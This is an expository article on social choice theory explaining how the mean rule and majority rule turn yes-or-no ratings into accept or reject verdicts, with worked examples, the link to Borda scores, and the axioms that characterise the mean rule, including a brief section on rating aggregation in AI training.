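# Aggregating yes-or-no ratings into accept or reject decisions: the axioms behind Borda-style mean rules

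## Turning yes-or-no ratings into accept or reject decisions

Groups often have to sort items into acceptable and unacceptable based on several people's opinions. For example, teachers divide a class into a higher and a lower set, or annotators mark which of a language model's answers are usable. Each member rates every item yes or no, and the group needs one verdict per item even when members disagree. Social choice theory, which studies how individual votes, preferences or judgements combine into a collective decision, treats this as an aggregation problem. An aggregation rule takes all the ratings and returns the verdicts, and theorists ask which rule a group has good reason to use.

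An *item* is a thing to be judged, a *rater* is a person or machine that judges it, and a *batch* is the set of items that the raters judge together. A *binary ballot* is one rater's yes-or-no marks on the whole batch. An item's *approval count* is the number of raters who marked it yes.

*Majority rule* accepts an item when more than half of its raters approve it, regardless of how many approvals other items receive. The *mean rule* accepts items whose approval count is above the batch average, rejects those below it, and treats those exactly at the average as tied.

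### A batch on which the two rules disagree

Duddy, Piggins and Zwicker (2014), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, motivate the mean rule with an example in which ten teachers must divide three students into a higher-ability and a lower-ability group. In the terms above, the teachers are raters who submit binary ballots, and the students are a batch of three items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
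|---|---|---|---|
| Four raters | yes | yes | no |
| Three raters | no | yes | yes |
| Three raters | yes | no | yes |
| Approval count | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Majority rule (more than 5) | accept | accept | accept |
| Mean rule (more than 20/3) | accept | accept | reject |

The three counts add up to 20, so the average is 20/3, or about 6.67. Item 3 falls short of it and the mean rule rejects it, although 60% of the raters approved it. That looks harsh until one notices that every ballot in the table contains a no. Majority rule accepts the whole batch, an outcome that none of the ten raters proposed, and for the teachers it defeats the purpose, since they set out to divide the class and end up with everyone in the top group. Duddy and colleagues therefore rule out all-yes and all-no, both as ballots and as outcomes. The mean rule can never accept or reject an entire batch, because a set of numbers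 cannot lie wholly on one side of its own average. (If all the counts are equal, every item is tied.)

A drawback of the mean rule is that adding an item can change the decisions on the others. Suppose the batch gains a fourth item, which all ten raters approve. The counts are now 7, 7, 6 and 10, so the average rises to 7.5 and only the new item is above it. Items 1 and 2 go from accepted to rejected, even though no rater has changed their rating of either. Majority rule, which is applied to each item separately, accepts all four.

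### One order, two places to cut

The *majority margin* between two items is the number of raters who prefer the first to the second, minus the number who prefer the second to the first. With yes-or-no ratings, this equals the difference between the items' approval counts. Raters who approved both items or neither express no preference between them, and they don't affect the difference in approval counts either. For example, four raters approved only item 1 and three approved only item 3, so the margin is 1, the same as the difference between their approval counts of 7 and 6.

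On binary ballots, approval counts order the batch from most to least approved, possibly with ties but without contradictions. With rankings, majority preferences can instead form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the standard example, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet. One third of a group ranks x over y over z, another third y over z over x, and the last third z over x over y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x.

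Majority rule and the mean rule therefore always rank items in the same order, and can differ only in how far down the list they accept. For the counts 7, 7 and 6, any bar of at least 6 and below 7 gives the mean rule's answer, and any lower bar accepts all three items. Majority rule fixes its bar at half the raters. The mean rule's bar, as a share of the raters, equals the share of yes marks in the whole batch, here 20 out of 30. It is above one half when raters are generous and below one half when they are strict, and it coincides with majority rule's bar when exactly half of all the marks are yes. Suppose ten strict raters each approve one item in a batch of four, and the counts are 3, 3, 2 and 2. The average is 2.5, so the mean rule accepts two items that 70% of the raters turned down, while majority rule rejects all four.

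### Picking, splitting and judging

Whether the acceptance threshold should vary with the batch depends on what the accept or reject decisions are for, and people collect yes-or-no ratings for at least three purposes.

One is to find the best item, which requires no bar. Duddy and colleagues recommend approval voting for this, which selects whatever has the most yes marks (in the example, a tie between items 1 and 2). However, a method for finding winners is poor at sorting. Brandl and Peters (2019), in *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*, imagine teachers who rank a class to form a beginners' group and an advanced group, and who all put the same student first. Any sensible method for picking winners returns only that student, so the advanced group has one member and the beginners' group is almost as mixed as the whole class was.

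Splitting a batch into two groups is a separate aim. The teachers want each group to be as even in ability as possible, and they care about the lower group as much as the upper one. The task is therefore symmetric, unlike picking a winner. If every rater reversed every judgement, the two groups should trade places. The split need not run from better to worse. Brandl and Peters mention experts who order political parties from left to right and want to divide them into two camps. Membership in such a group is relative, since a student who belongs in the upper half of one class may belong in the lower half of a stronger one. A threshold that depends on the batch suits this aim, for which Duddy and colleagues designed the mean rule.

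Other decisions judge each item against a fixed standard, such as whether a defendant is guilty or a technology is safe. All the items may pass, or none, and the verdict on one should not change because a better one is added. Condorcet's jury theorem is a classic argument for using majority rule on such questions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, if every juror has the same better-than-even but imperfect chance of being right, and the jurors err independently, then a majority verdict is more reliable than any single juror's and approaches certainty as the jury grows.

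The mean rule is poorly suited to this third job. Suppose nine of ten raters find all three items in order and the tenth objects only to item 3. The approval counts are 10, 10 and 9, and their average is about 9.67, so the rule rejects item 3 despite its 90% approval. The nine all-yes ballots have no effect on this result, because each one raises every count and the average by one. Ignoring such ballots does no harm for the teachers, who have agreed in advance that the class needs dividing, but it loses important information when raters check answers for errors and find none.

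Duddy and colleagues warn against using the mean rule merely because the ballots have the right form. Their counterexample is a hiring panel that marks job applicants yes or no for interview. The panel members care how many people they invite, but the mean rule doesn't take that number into account.

### What an axiom is, and what a characterisation theorem can justify

Examples like these can reveal a rule's flaws, but they rarely settle which rule to adopt, because there are so many candidates. Three raters who vote yes or no on a single item can produce eight patterns of votes. If a rule can assign accept, reject or tie to each pattern, even this small problem has 3^8 = 6,561 possible rules, most of them absurd.

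Social choice theorists use axioms to narrow down the possible rules. An axiom here is a requirement on the rule, such as treating all raters equally. It need not be self-evident, and anyone may reject it. A characterisation theorem shows that a particular rule, or family of rules, is the only one that satisfies every axiom on a given list.

Kenneth May's theorem of 1952, an early and simple case, shows that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options, such as accept and reject, that meets four conditions. The rule must return an answer for every possible pattern of votes. It must treat all voters alike. It must treat the two options alike, so that reversing every vote reverses the decision. It must also respond positively to votes, meaning that if some voters switch towards accept, the decision cannot move towards reject, and a tie becomes accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia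 of Philosophy notes that the theorem also helps identify which conditions other rules violate. A dictatorship fails to treat voters alike. A rule that requires two thirds of the votes to convict and otherwise acquits fails to treat the options alike, though a court may have excellent reasons to want this.

Anyone who accepts every axiom in a characterisation theorem, for the kind of ballot and verdict at hand, is committed to the rule, so anyone who dislikes the rule has to say which axiom to give up. Brandl and Peters count characterisations among the strongest reasons for using a rule, and they are right that few other arguments exclude every rival at once. But these reasons are no stronger than the axioms. None of May's conditions concerns whether verdicts are correct, so his theorem cannot show that majorities tend to be right. Showing that takes a different kind of argument, with assumptions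 about how raters err. *Computational Social Choice 2020* (2020), a set of course notes, distinguishes *normative* characterisations, which single out rules with appealing properties, from *epistemic* ones, which single out the rules most likely to find the truly best option.

May's theorem, applied to each item in a batch separately, selects majority rule. Applying it this way assumes that the verdict on an item should depend only on the marks for that item. The mean rule breaks this assumption, and there is a good reason to drop it when the aim is a split. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, study groups that take yes-or-no positions on several issues when some combinations of positions are forbidden. They call a rule independent if the group's position on each issue depends only on the members' positions on that issue, and they also require the group to adopt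 any position its members hold unanimously. They identify exactly which restrictions on the combinations leave dictatorship as the only rule that meets both requirements. Forbidding only all-yes and all-no is enough when the batch has three or more items. Majority rule is independent, respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it must fail to produce a split for some batches, including the 7-7-6 batch. A group that insists on a split and will not let one rater decide must therefore let the marks for one item affect the verdicts on others, or accept ties.

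### Where the mean rule comes from

The idea behind the mean rule is much older than the rule. Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and navigator, argued that the candidate with the most votes need not be the one the voters prefer. His memoir, which De Grazia (1953) translated in *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System*, describes a candidate who comes first only because two stronger rivals split their supporters. Borda compares the rivals to athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a weaker third. His remedy, now known as the Borda count, was to have each voter rank all the candidates and to award points in equal steps. He reasoned that nothing in a ranking of three suggests the middle candidate is closer to the top than to the bottom. The Academy of Sciences in Paris used the method for its own elections for a time.

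In 1974 Peyton Young characterised the Borda count by four axioms. A year later Robert Wilson proposed the general framework of yes-or-no positions on several issues. According to Dokow and Holzman, he wanted to show that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining preferences extends to other kinds of attributes. In a 2016 journal article, Duddy and colleagues translated Young's axioms into Wilson's framework, asked which rule satisfies them, and arrived at the mean rule.

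The same paper introduced the *Borda mean rule* for raters who submit rankings. This rule accepts items with an above-average Borda score and rejects those below average. On binary ballots, it gives the same verdicts as the mean rule. Brandl and Peters characterised the Borda mean rule in 2019. Their proof covers rankings but does not work when raters may submit only binary ballots, so the mean rule has a separate characterisation theorem with different axioms.

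### Where such verdicts arise in AI training

The examples in this literature involve teachers and voters, but developers of AI systems face the same problem at several points. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a language model's responses, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements as a numerical score. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If several people mark the same response and disagree, someone has to decide what label the reward model should learn from. Developers also filter data before further training, keeping only the examples that pass, and they increasingly use AI judges, language models instructed to grade other models' output, which can disagree just as people do. Developers have all three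 aims in this work: choosing the best of several responses, separating better from worse responses to one prompt, and checking each response for safety or factual accuracy. The choice of rule can change what a model learns. If a prompt is easy and most raters approve every response to it, majority rule labels all the responses good, while the mean rule labels those with the fewest approvals bad, unless all the counts are equal.

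## How the mean rule works and what it optimises

In a batch of k items, y(x) is the approval count of item x and ȳ is the average approval count across the batch. The mean rule accepts x if y(x) > ȳ, rejects x if y(x) < ȳ, and returns a tie if y(x) = ȳ.

One counts the yes marks for each item, adds the counts to get a total Y, and compares k × y(x) with Y, which gives the same answer without fractions. For the teachers' counts of 7, 7 and 6, the total is 20. Items 1 and 2 pass because 3 × 7 = 21 is above 20, and item 3 fails because 3 × 6 = 18 is below it. The procedure reads each mark once, so the work grows in proportion to the number of marks.

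Approval counts are whole numbers, so an item can tie with the average only when the average is a whole number too. In a batch of ten items, this means the total number of approvals must be a multiple of ten. Duddy and colleagues' formal model gives a tied item a verdict of 0, alongside +1 for accept and −1 for reject. When every item must be either accepted or rejected, they let each tied item go to either side and count all the resulting splits as joint winners. With counts of 3, 2 and 1, for example, the average is 2, so the middle item may be accepted with the first or rejected with the third. A group that needs exactly one split needs its own tie-breaking rule.

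### What each rater contributes

An item's verdict depends on the difference between its yes count and the average count, y(x) − ȳ, which is the sum of separate contributions from the raters. A rater who approves a of the k items adds 1 to the count of each approved item and raises the average by a/k. That rater therefore contributes 1 − a/k to the difference for each approved item and −a/k for every other item.

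In the teachers' example, every ballot approves two of the three items, so it adds 1/3 to the distance of each approved item and subtracts 2/3 from the distance of the other. Six raters approve item 3 and four do not, so its distance is 6 × 1/3 − 4 × 2/3 = −2/3, which matches 6 − 20/3.

The contributions vary more in a larger batch. With ten items they are:

| Items the rater approves | Added to each approved item | Added to each other item |
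|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| 5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | (no other items) |

If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, then a/k is the rater's average mark, and the rule subtracts it from each of the rater's marks. This removes any general leniency or strictness. An all-yes ballot therefore has no effect, and a rater who approves nearly everything affects the result mainly through the few items they reject.

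However, the subtraction is the same whether a rater is lenient or has looked carefully and found that nine items in ten are good. Suppose nine careful raters mark ten items, and each finds fault with a different one. Nine of the items then have 8 approvals and the tenth has 9. The average is 8.1, so the mean rule rejects nine items, each approved by eight of the nine raters. Each rejected item scores −0.1, because its one no counts for −0.9 and its eight yes marks add up to only +0.8.

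Removing leniency doesn't give raters equal influence either. When a rater approves a of the k items in a batch, the contributions of that ballot always sum to zero, but their absolute sizes sum to 2a(k − a)/k, which is largest when the rater approves half the batch. With ten items, the total is 5 for a rater who approves five and 1.8 for a rater who approves one or nine. A strategic rater could exploit this difference.

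### The link to Borda's scores

The *symmetric Borda score* of an item, β(x), is the sum of its majority margins against all the other items. On binary ballots, the margin between x and another item z is y(x) − y(z). Adding these differences over the whole batch, where the comparison of x with itself contributes zero, gives

β(x) = k × y(x) − Y = k × (y(x) − ȳ).

The symmetric Borda score is therefore k times the item's signed distance from the average, and it is positive exactly when the mean rule accepts the item. In the teachers' example, item 3 has a margin of −1 against each of the other two items, so its score is −2, which is three times its signed distance of −2/3. Duddy and colleagues use this identity to prove that the mean rule and the Borda mean rule give the same verdicts on binary ballots.

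Borda's method, which awards points in equal steps, gives the same scores. In its symmetric form, each item receives the number of items ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, so a ranking of three items awards 2, 0 and −2. A ballot that approves two items out of three resembles a ranking with a tie for first place. The tied items each receive the average of 2 and 0, so the ballot awards 1, 1 and −2. These are the contributions of +1/3, +1/3 and −2/3 from above, multiplied by three. The mean rule therefore treats a yes-or-no ballot as a coarse ranking, using the rater's view of which items are better but not whether they are good enough.

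Borda scores rank the items, but they don't by themselves justify cutting the ranking at the average. Brandl and Peters point out that the Borda mean rule is the first round of Nanson's rule, an older method for picking a winner that repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores. On binary ballots, repeating the cut would leave only the most approved item or items, so the mean rule needs an argument for stopping after one cut.

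### Cutting at the mean minimises tension

Duddy and colleagues find such an argument in the teachers' wish to make each group as even as possible. They define the *tension* between two students as the absolute difference between their levels of ability. The total tension of a split is the sum over all pairs in the same group. Nobody observes ability directly, so they use approval counts instead. With counts of 7, 7 and 6, the undivided class has a total tension of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Separating student 3 reduces this to 0, while separating student 2 reduces it to 1.

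The theorem covers splits in which no item in the upper part scores lower than any item in the lower part. Among these splits, a cut at the mean leaves the least total tension. The proof starts with this cut and shows that tension rises whenever moving it transfers an item scoring above or below the mean to the other part.

A shorter proof looks at the tension that a cut removes. The total before the cut is fixed, so leaving the least tension is the same as removing the most. A cut removes the differences between the items in the upper part U and those in the lower part L. If the split respects the order, each of these differences is an upper score minus a lower score. Write d(x) for an item's score minus the mean, and |U| and |L| for the sizes of the two parts. Each upper item appears in |L| of the separated pairs and each lower item in |U| of them, so the removed tension is

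|L| × (sum of d over U) − |U| × (sum of d over L).

Distances from a mean add up to zero, so the sum over L is the negative of the sum over U. Since |L| + |U| = k, the expression reduces to

k × (sum of d over U).

This is largest when U contains every item above the mean and no item below it. An item exactly at the mean adds zero whether or not it is in U. The proof works for any numerical scores, so it also covers ratings on a scale.

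Without the order condition, the mean rule would not always minimise total tension. Suppose five raters give five items approval counts of 0, 2, 2, 2 and 5. The mean is 2.2, so the mean rule accepts only the item with 5 approvals. The other four contain three differences of 2, for a total tension of 6. The remaining splits that respect the order give totals of 7, 8 or 9. But if the items with 0 and 5 form one group and the three items with 2 form the other, the total is only 5, because one difference of 5 adds less than three differences of 2. For the teachers, such a split would be absurd because it puts the strongest and the weakest student in the same class. Duddy and colleagues add the order condition to exclude it.

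### When low tension is worth having

Other ways of measuring evenness put the cut between accepted and rejected items in a different place. A common statistical method chooses the two groups that minimise the sum of squared distances between items and their group's mean. Suppose ten raters judge ten items, of which eight receive no approvals, one receives 3 and one receives 10. The mean is 1.3 approvals per item.

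| Accepted items | Tension left | Squared distances left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 10 | 7 | 24.5 |
| 10 only | 24 | 8 |

The mean rule accepts the items with 3 and 10 approvals, while the method based on squares accepts only the item with 10. The difference comes from dividing by group size, not from squaring. The sum of squared distances around a group's mean equals the sum of squared differences over all pairs in the group, divided by the size of the group. Without that division, the mean rule's split has the lower total, 49 against 72. Tension is not divided by group size, so large groups weigh heavily in it. A group of nine contains 36 pairs, while a group of two contains one. Although the item with 3 approvals is closer to the zeros than to the 10, accepting it lowers tension because it removes eight differences of 3 and adds only one difference of 7.

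Minimising tension makes sense if each mismatched pair does separate harm and the harms add up. This might be true in a school where students at different levels slow each other down. The school would then be right to move the middle student up, even though that student would be further from their only classmate than from anyone in the other group. If the aim is to find natural clusters or to summarise the batch by two typical scores, the method based on squares is more suitable, and the 3 belongs with the zeros.

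Many selections need neither measure. *Approval-Based Shortlisting* (2020), a study of how groups reduce a long list of books, films or people to a short one, reports that organisers most often take either a fixed number of the most approved items or every item that more than a fixed percentage of voters approve. Neither method takes into account how similar the discarded items are, and a book prize jury has no reason to consider that similarity.

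Approval counts are also a weak measure of ability. If one student is only slightly better than another, but all ten teachers draw their line between the two, the counts are 10 and 0. If one student is far better but both are clearly above every teacher's line, the counts are 10 and 10. The theorem guarantees the least tension as measured by approval counts, which may be a poor guide to tension in the classroom.

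### The split that agrees most with the raters

A second justification assumes nothing about ability, because it compares a split only with the ballots. Brandl and Peters describe its measure of agreement, which scores every combination of an accepted item, a rejected item and a rater. The split gains a point if the rater prefers the accepted item, loses a point if the rater prefers the rejected one, and scores nothing if the rater has no preference. For a given pair of items, the points from all raters add up to the majority margin, so the split's agreement score is the sum of the margins of accepted items over rejected ones.

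No split has a higher agreement score than the one the mean rule returns. To see this, add up the symmetric Borda scores of the accepted items. Each margin between two accepted items appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves exactly the margins of accepted items over rejected ones. Hence

agreement score = sum of β over the accepted items.

Accepting every item with a positive Borda score and rejecting every item with a negative one maximises this sum. In the teachers' example, the Borda scores are 1, 1 and −2, so accepting items 1 and 2 gives a sum of 2, while accepting only item 1 gives 1. Accepting all three items gives 0, because there are no rejected items to compare them with.

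This argument doesn't depend on the order condition. For the counts 0, 2, 2, 2 and 5, the Borda scores are −11, −1, −1, −1 and 14. The mean rule accepts only the item with count 5, which gives an agreement score of 14. Accepting the items with counts 0 and 5 together gives only 14 − 11 = 3, because the raters' low opinion of the first item counts against accepting it.

With binary ballots, the agreement score of a split that respects the order equals the tension it removes, because both are k times the sum of the accepted items' distances from the average. The tension argument and the agreement argument therefore rest on the same calculation and should not count as independent support for the rule. The agreement argument also holds when raters submit rankings, since it relies only on the fact that a margin changes sign when the two items trade places.

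### The Kemeny family and the treatment of shared ties

The idea of maximising pairwise agreement comes from John Kemeny, who proposed in 1959 that a group should adopt the ranking that agrees most with its members' rankings. *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (Zwicker, 2018) extends the idea to other kinds of ballot and outcome. In its (j,k)-Kemeny rule, each ballot sorts the items into j ordered levels, and the outcome is the sorting into k ordered levels with the highest agreement score. Several familiar rules are special cases. The last column of the table shows how hard the outcome is to compute.

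| What each rater submits | What the group wants | Resulting rule | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Two levels | Mean rule | Easy |
| Two levels | One winner | Approval voting | Easy |
| One favourite | One winner | Plurality voting | Easy |
| A ranking | Two levels | Borda mean rule | Easy |
| A ranking | One winner | Borda count | Easy |
| Three levels | Three levels | A new rule | Hard |
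| A ranking | A ranking | Kemeny's rule | Hard |

As the table shows, the mean rule and approval voting can produce different results from the same ballots because they maximise the same score over different sets of outcomes. Membership of the family is weak evidence that a rule is good, since the family also includes plurality voting, whose faults Borda designed his method to correct.

The agreement score is also debatable because it ignores pairs of items that the outcome places on the same side, even if many raters did the same. An alternative score could add a point for each rater who also places such a pair on the same side. Suppose there are five raters and three items. One rater approves only item 1, two approve only item 2, and two approve items 1 and 3. The approval counts are 3, 2 and 2, so the mean rule accepts only item 1, with an agreement score of 2. Accepting items 1 and 3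 scores 1. With the added points, the scores become 3 and 5, so accepting items 1 and 3 now beats accepting only item 1, because four of the five raters treated items 1 and 3 alike.

In an earlier conference paper, *Universal and Symmetric Scoring Rules for Binary Relations* (2014), Zwicker listed the mean rule as the result of rewarding shared ties on binary ballots. His later paper says this is wrong, and the five-rater example confirms the correction. Rewarding shared ties makes no difference if the ballots or the outcomes are full rankings, which contain no ties, but it matters when both are binary, as they are for the mean rule.

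Which version is better depends on what raters mean by their ballots. If a teacher who puts two students in the same group means that they belong together, a measure of agreement should give credit for keeping them together, and the mean rule does not. If the teacher had to put each student in one group or the other, two equal marks may be little evidence of how similar the students are, and ignoring them is reasonable.

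### Why three levels are harder than two

A batch of 100 items has more than 10^30 possible splits, but the mean rule doesn't require searching through them. A split's agreement score is the sum of separate item scores, so each item can be decided from the sign of its own score. With three levels on both the ballots and the outcome, however, Zwicker proves that finding the best outcome is NP-hard. No known method solves every such problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

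The difficulty comes from majority cycles like Condorcet's, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, all by the same margin. In a two-level outcome, following the cycle back to its start means moving up as many times as down, so the gains and losses in agreement cancel. A three-level outcome can put x at the top, y in the middle and z at the bottom, which agrees with two of the three majorities and overrules only one, a net gain. When many cycles share items, the placement that gains most from one cycle may lose on another, and the best compromise can be very hard to find. Zwicker shows that an efficient method for finding it would also solve max cut, the hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them.

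Binary ballots never create cycles, because the margin of x over z plus the margin of z over w always equals the margin of x over w. This makes it easy to sort items into three levels from binary ballots. Some best outcome follows the order of approval, so a computer only has to try positions for two cuts. The problem becomes hard only when ballots and outcomes both have at least three levels.

Cycles can cause trouble even when the majority preferences don't show them. Suppose x beats y by 5 votes, y beats z by 5, and x beats z by only 1. There is no open cycle, but if the margins were differences between scores, x would beat z by 10. These margins are the sum of score differences of 2, 2 and 4 and a hidden cycle of strength 3 running from x to y to z and back to x. Every set of margins can be split this way into a part that follows from Borda scores and a cyclic part. Zwicker proves that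 the three-level problem stays hard even when all the cycles are hidden.

Duddy and colleagues use this division to argue further that the mean rule is the proper counterpart of the Borda count, since both depend only on the part that follows from Borda scores. They admit that the argument would be stronger if they could also show that the two rules use this information in analogous ways. As it stands, the argument cannot justify where the mean rule places the cut, because a rule that accepted the upper half of the items by Borda score would use the same information.

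Hardness results of this kind concern the worst cases in large batches. Zwicker's example of a three-level task is a hiring subcommittee whose members sort applications into those the full committee should read, those that are unsuitable, and a reserve group. A computer can check every way of sorting a dozen applications, since there are at most 3^12 = 531,441, but a hundred applications can be sorted in about 5 × 10^47 ways, which is too many to check individually.

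## The four axioms that single out the mean rule for yes-or-no ratings

Duddy and colleagues characterise the mean rule by four requirements adapted from Young's axioms for the Borda count. These requirements apply to the rule itself, whereas low tension and high agreement are reasons to use it that depend on its results.

The theorem covers batches of two or more items and assumes that no ballot or outcome is all yes or all no. The rule must work for every finite group of raters, including a single person, because some of the axioms compare groups of different sizes. It may declare every item tied. The mean rule is the only such rule that is neutral, faithful, cancellative and consistent.

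### What the axioms require

*Neutrality* requires that renaming the items only renames the verdicts. If students 1 and 3 trade places on every teacher's ballot, their verdicts must trade places too. A neutral rule cannot favour an item for coming first in the list or hold it to a stricter standard than another. For students, this is a matter of fairness. Neutrality is less attractive when mistakes matter more for some items than for others. A developer might want near-unanimous support for an answer about drug doses but only a bare majority for one about films, and no neutral rule can make that distinction within a batch. Neutrality does allow the marks on one item to affect the verdict on another. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, who study how groups combine judgements on several issues, prefer neutrality to a condition called systematicity. They criticise systematicity because it stops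 a group from choosing issues with more votes over issues with fewer.

*Faithfulness* requires the outcome to match the ballot when there is only one rater. If the only teacher approves students 1 and 2, the rule must accept those two and reject student 3. This seems the best answer when there is no other information, but one ballot may be too little to act on. A laboratory that requires two reviewers to approve a response before anyone uses it deliberately violates faithfulness.

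The mean rule is faithful only because of the restriction on ballots. When a lone rater approves some but not all of the items, the average rating is strictly between 0 and 1, so each approved item is above it and each rejected item is below. If a lone rater approved every item, every item would be at the average, and the rule would return a complete tie instead of accepting them all.

*Cancellation* requires a complete tie whenever every item has as many yes marks as no marks. Suppose one teacher approves students 1 and 2 and another approves only student 3. Each student then has one yes and one no. A rule that didn't return a tie would have to favor one kind of mark, one of the teachers or one of the students. Sometimes unequal weights are right. If half the reviewers think a response is dangerous, a cautious developer will reject it. If an experienced doctor and a first-year student disagree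 about a diagnosis, most people would give the doctor's opinion more weight.

*Consistency* applies when two separate groups of raters merge. If one group accepts an item and the other accepts it or ties, the merged group must accept it, and the same holds for rejection. Suppose six colleagues join the ten teachers whose counts were 7, 7 and 6. Three of the newcomers approve only student 2, and three approve students 2 and 3. Their counts are 0, 6 and 3, with an average of 3, so they tie on student 3, whom the ten teachers reject. The merged counts are 7, 13 and 9, with an average of about 9.67, so the mean rule rejects student 3, as consistency requires. The mean rule always satisfies consistency because an item's distances from the average in the two groups, here −2/3 and 0, add up to its distance in the merged group.

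Duddy and colleagues see the axiom as similar in spirit to the Pareto principle, the idea that a group should respect what all its members agree on. If the arts teachers put a student in the higher group and the science teachers agree or are indifferent, it would be strange for the full staff not to do the same.

The argument is weaker when a tie means that the evidence is unclear. Suppose a developer accepts responses that at least 60% of raters approve, rejects those that at most 40% approve, and sends the rest to an expert. A response gets six approvals from one group of ten raters and is accepted. It gets five from a second group of ten and goes to the expert. When the groups are merged, it has eleven approvals out of twenty, or 55%, and still goes to the expert. This breaks consistency, but it is a sensible way to handle doubtful cases. The axiom also assumes that both groups rate the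 whole batch, which real groups often don't do. For rankings, theorists use a related axiom called reinforcement, which applies the idea to whole splits instead of single items.

### Why only the mean rule passes

The first step of the proof is to merge a group of raters with a second group that submits the opposite ballots. Every item then has as many yes marks as no marks, so cancellation gives the merged group a complete tie. If the first group accepts an item, the second must reject it, because otherwise consistency would make the merged group accept it. Reversing all the ballots therefore reverses every verdict, and tied items stay tied.

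It follows that the verdicts depend only on how many yes and no marks each item receives, not on how the raters combined those marks on their ballots. If two groups have matching counts for every item, a third group with the opposite counts balances either of them. Both must therefore have the opposite verdicts to the third group's, so their own verdicts are the same. Who cast which ballot also makes no difference. May had to assume this, but here it follows from cancellation and consistency.

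If two groups both tie on an item, the merged group must also tie, although consistency does not directly cover this case. Suppose the merged group accepted the item. Adding the opposite of each group, which also ties, would not change that verdict. But the whole collection would then be balanced, so cancellation requires a tie. The same argument shows that the merged group cannot reject the item.

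Next, suppose all the items have the same approval count. Swapping two of them on every ballot leaves the counts unchanged, so the verdicts stay the same. By neutrality, the swap must also exchange the two items' verdicts, so those verdicts must be equal. This holds for every pair, so all the items have the same verdict. Since the rule may not accept everything or reject everything, that verdict is a tie.

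If one item has strictly more approvals than any other, the rule must accept it. For example, if three items have counts of 5, 4 and 1, adding one rater who approves only item 2 and four who approve only item 3 brings every count to 5, so the merged group ties on all three items. Each added rater rejects item 1, so by faithfulness and consistency the added group rejects it too. The original group must therefore have accepted item 1, since otherwise the merged group would reject it. The rule must also reject an item with strictly the fewest approvals. Reversing every ballot gives that item the most approvals, so the reversed group accepts it and the original group rejects it.

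In their 2014 working paper, Duddy and colleagues add as many raters as the leading item has approvals, which can force an added rater to submit a forbidden all-no ballot. With counts of 3, 2 and 2, for example, the three added raters would have only two yes marks between them. Adding one rater for each missing approval, as above, avoids this.

The last step reduces every other case to these. To judge item x in a batch of k items, make k − 1 copies of the group of raters. In each copy, rotate the names of the other items by one more place, so that over all the copies each of them takes each of the others' counts once. The verdict on x is the same in every copy, so it is also the verdict of all the copies merged. In the merged group, x has (k − 1) × y(x) approvals and every other item has Y − y(x), where Y is the total number of yes marks. Item x is therefore strictly highest, strictly lowest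 or level with all the others, and

(k − 1) × y(x) > Y − y(x) exactly when k × y(x) > Y.

This is the mean rule's test for acceptance. For student 3 in the teachers' example, two copies give 12 approvals against 14 for each of the others, so the rule must reject. For student 1, they give 14 approvals against 13 for each of the others, so the rule must accept.

### Four rules that each break one axiom

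In batches of three or more items, none of the axioms follows from the other three. Duddy and colleagues show this with four rules.

| Rule | How it decides | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted mean rule | Accepts items below the average and rejects those above it | Faithfulness |
| Unanimity rule | Accepts or rejects an item only if all raters agree, and otherwise ties | Consistency |
| Most senior rater | Copies the ballot of the most senior rater present | Cancellation |
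| Privileged item | Applies the mean rule to one item and compares the others with it | Neutrality |

If a lone rater approves items 1 and 2 of three, the inverted mean rule accepts only item 3. The unanimity rule accepts an item that everyone in one group approves, but if this group merges with another whose members disagree, the verdict becomes a tie. The rule that defers to the most senior rater is consistent, since the most senior person in a merged group was the most senior in one of its parts. But when two raters submit opposite ballots, it follows the more senior one instead of declaring a tie.

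A rule with a privileged item accepts the other items that have more approvals than it does and rejects those that have fewer. Items with equally many get the same verdict as the privileged item. Suppose item 1 is privileged, four raters approve items 1 and 2, and a fifth approves items 1 and 3. The counts are 5, 4 and 1. Item 1 is above the average of 3.33, so the rule accepts it and rejects the other two. If items 1 and 2 trade places on every ballot, the counts become 4, 5 and 1, and the rule accepts both items 1 and 2. This violates neutrality, which requires the rule to reject item 1 after the swap because it rejected item 2 before.

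Without faithfulness, the inverted mean rule is nearly the only alternative to the mean rule. The proof uses faithfulness only to establish that a rater who approves a single item counts against the others. If such a rater counts in favour of the others, the same steps lead to the inverted mean rule, and if the rater's ballot produces a tie, they lead to a rule that ties on everything. Bubboloni and Gori (2024), in *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule*, prove a similar result for rules that pick winners. Neutrality, cancellation and consistency (in the version for whole outcomes) leave only the rules that pick the highest Borda scores, pick the lowest, or declare every item a winner. Faithfulness therefore requires little more than that a rule use the ballots and count a yes in an item's favour.

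### Majority rule satisfies all four axioms

Majority rule, the mean rule's main competitor, satisfies all four axioms, so it is not among the four examples. It is neutral because the threshold is half the raters for every item. It is faithful because a lone rater's marks decide the outcome. It is cancellative because equal numbers of yes and no marks give a tie. It is consistent because if yes marks outnumber no marks in one group and at least equal them in another, they outnumber them in the combined group. The theorem excludes majority rule only because majority rule can accept or reject the whole batch.

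The proof uses the restriction on outcomes at the step about equal counts. Suppose three raters each approve a different two of three items, so every item has two approvals. Majority rule accepts all three items, while the mean rule ties on all three. Majority rule has the properties established in the earlier steps of the proof, since it reverses its verdicts when the ballots reverse, uses only the counts, and gives equally approved items the same verdict. The four axioms do not require that shared verdict to be a tie. With only two items, the two rules always agree, because every permitted ballot approves exactly one item and the average number of approvals per item is therefore half the number of raters.

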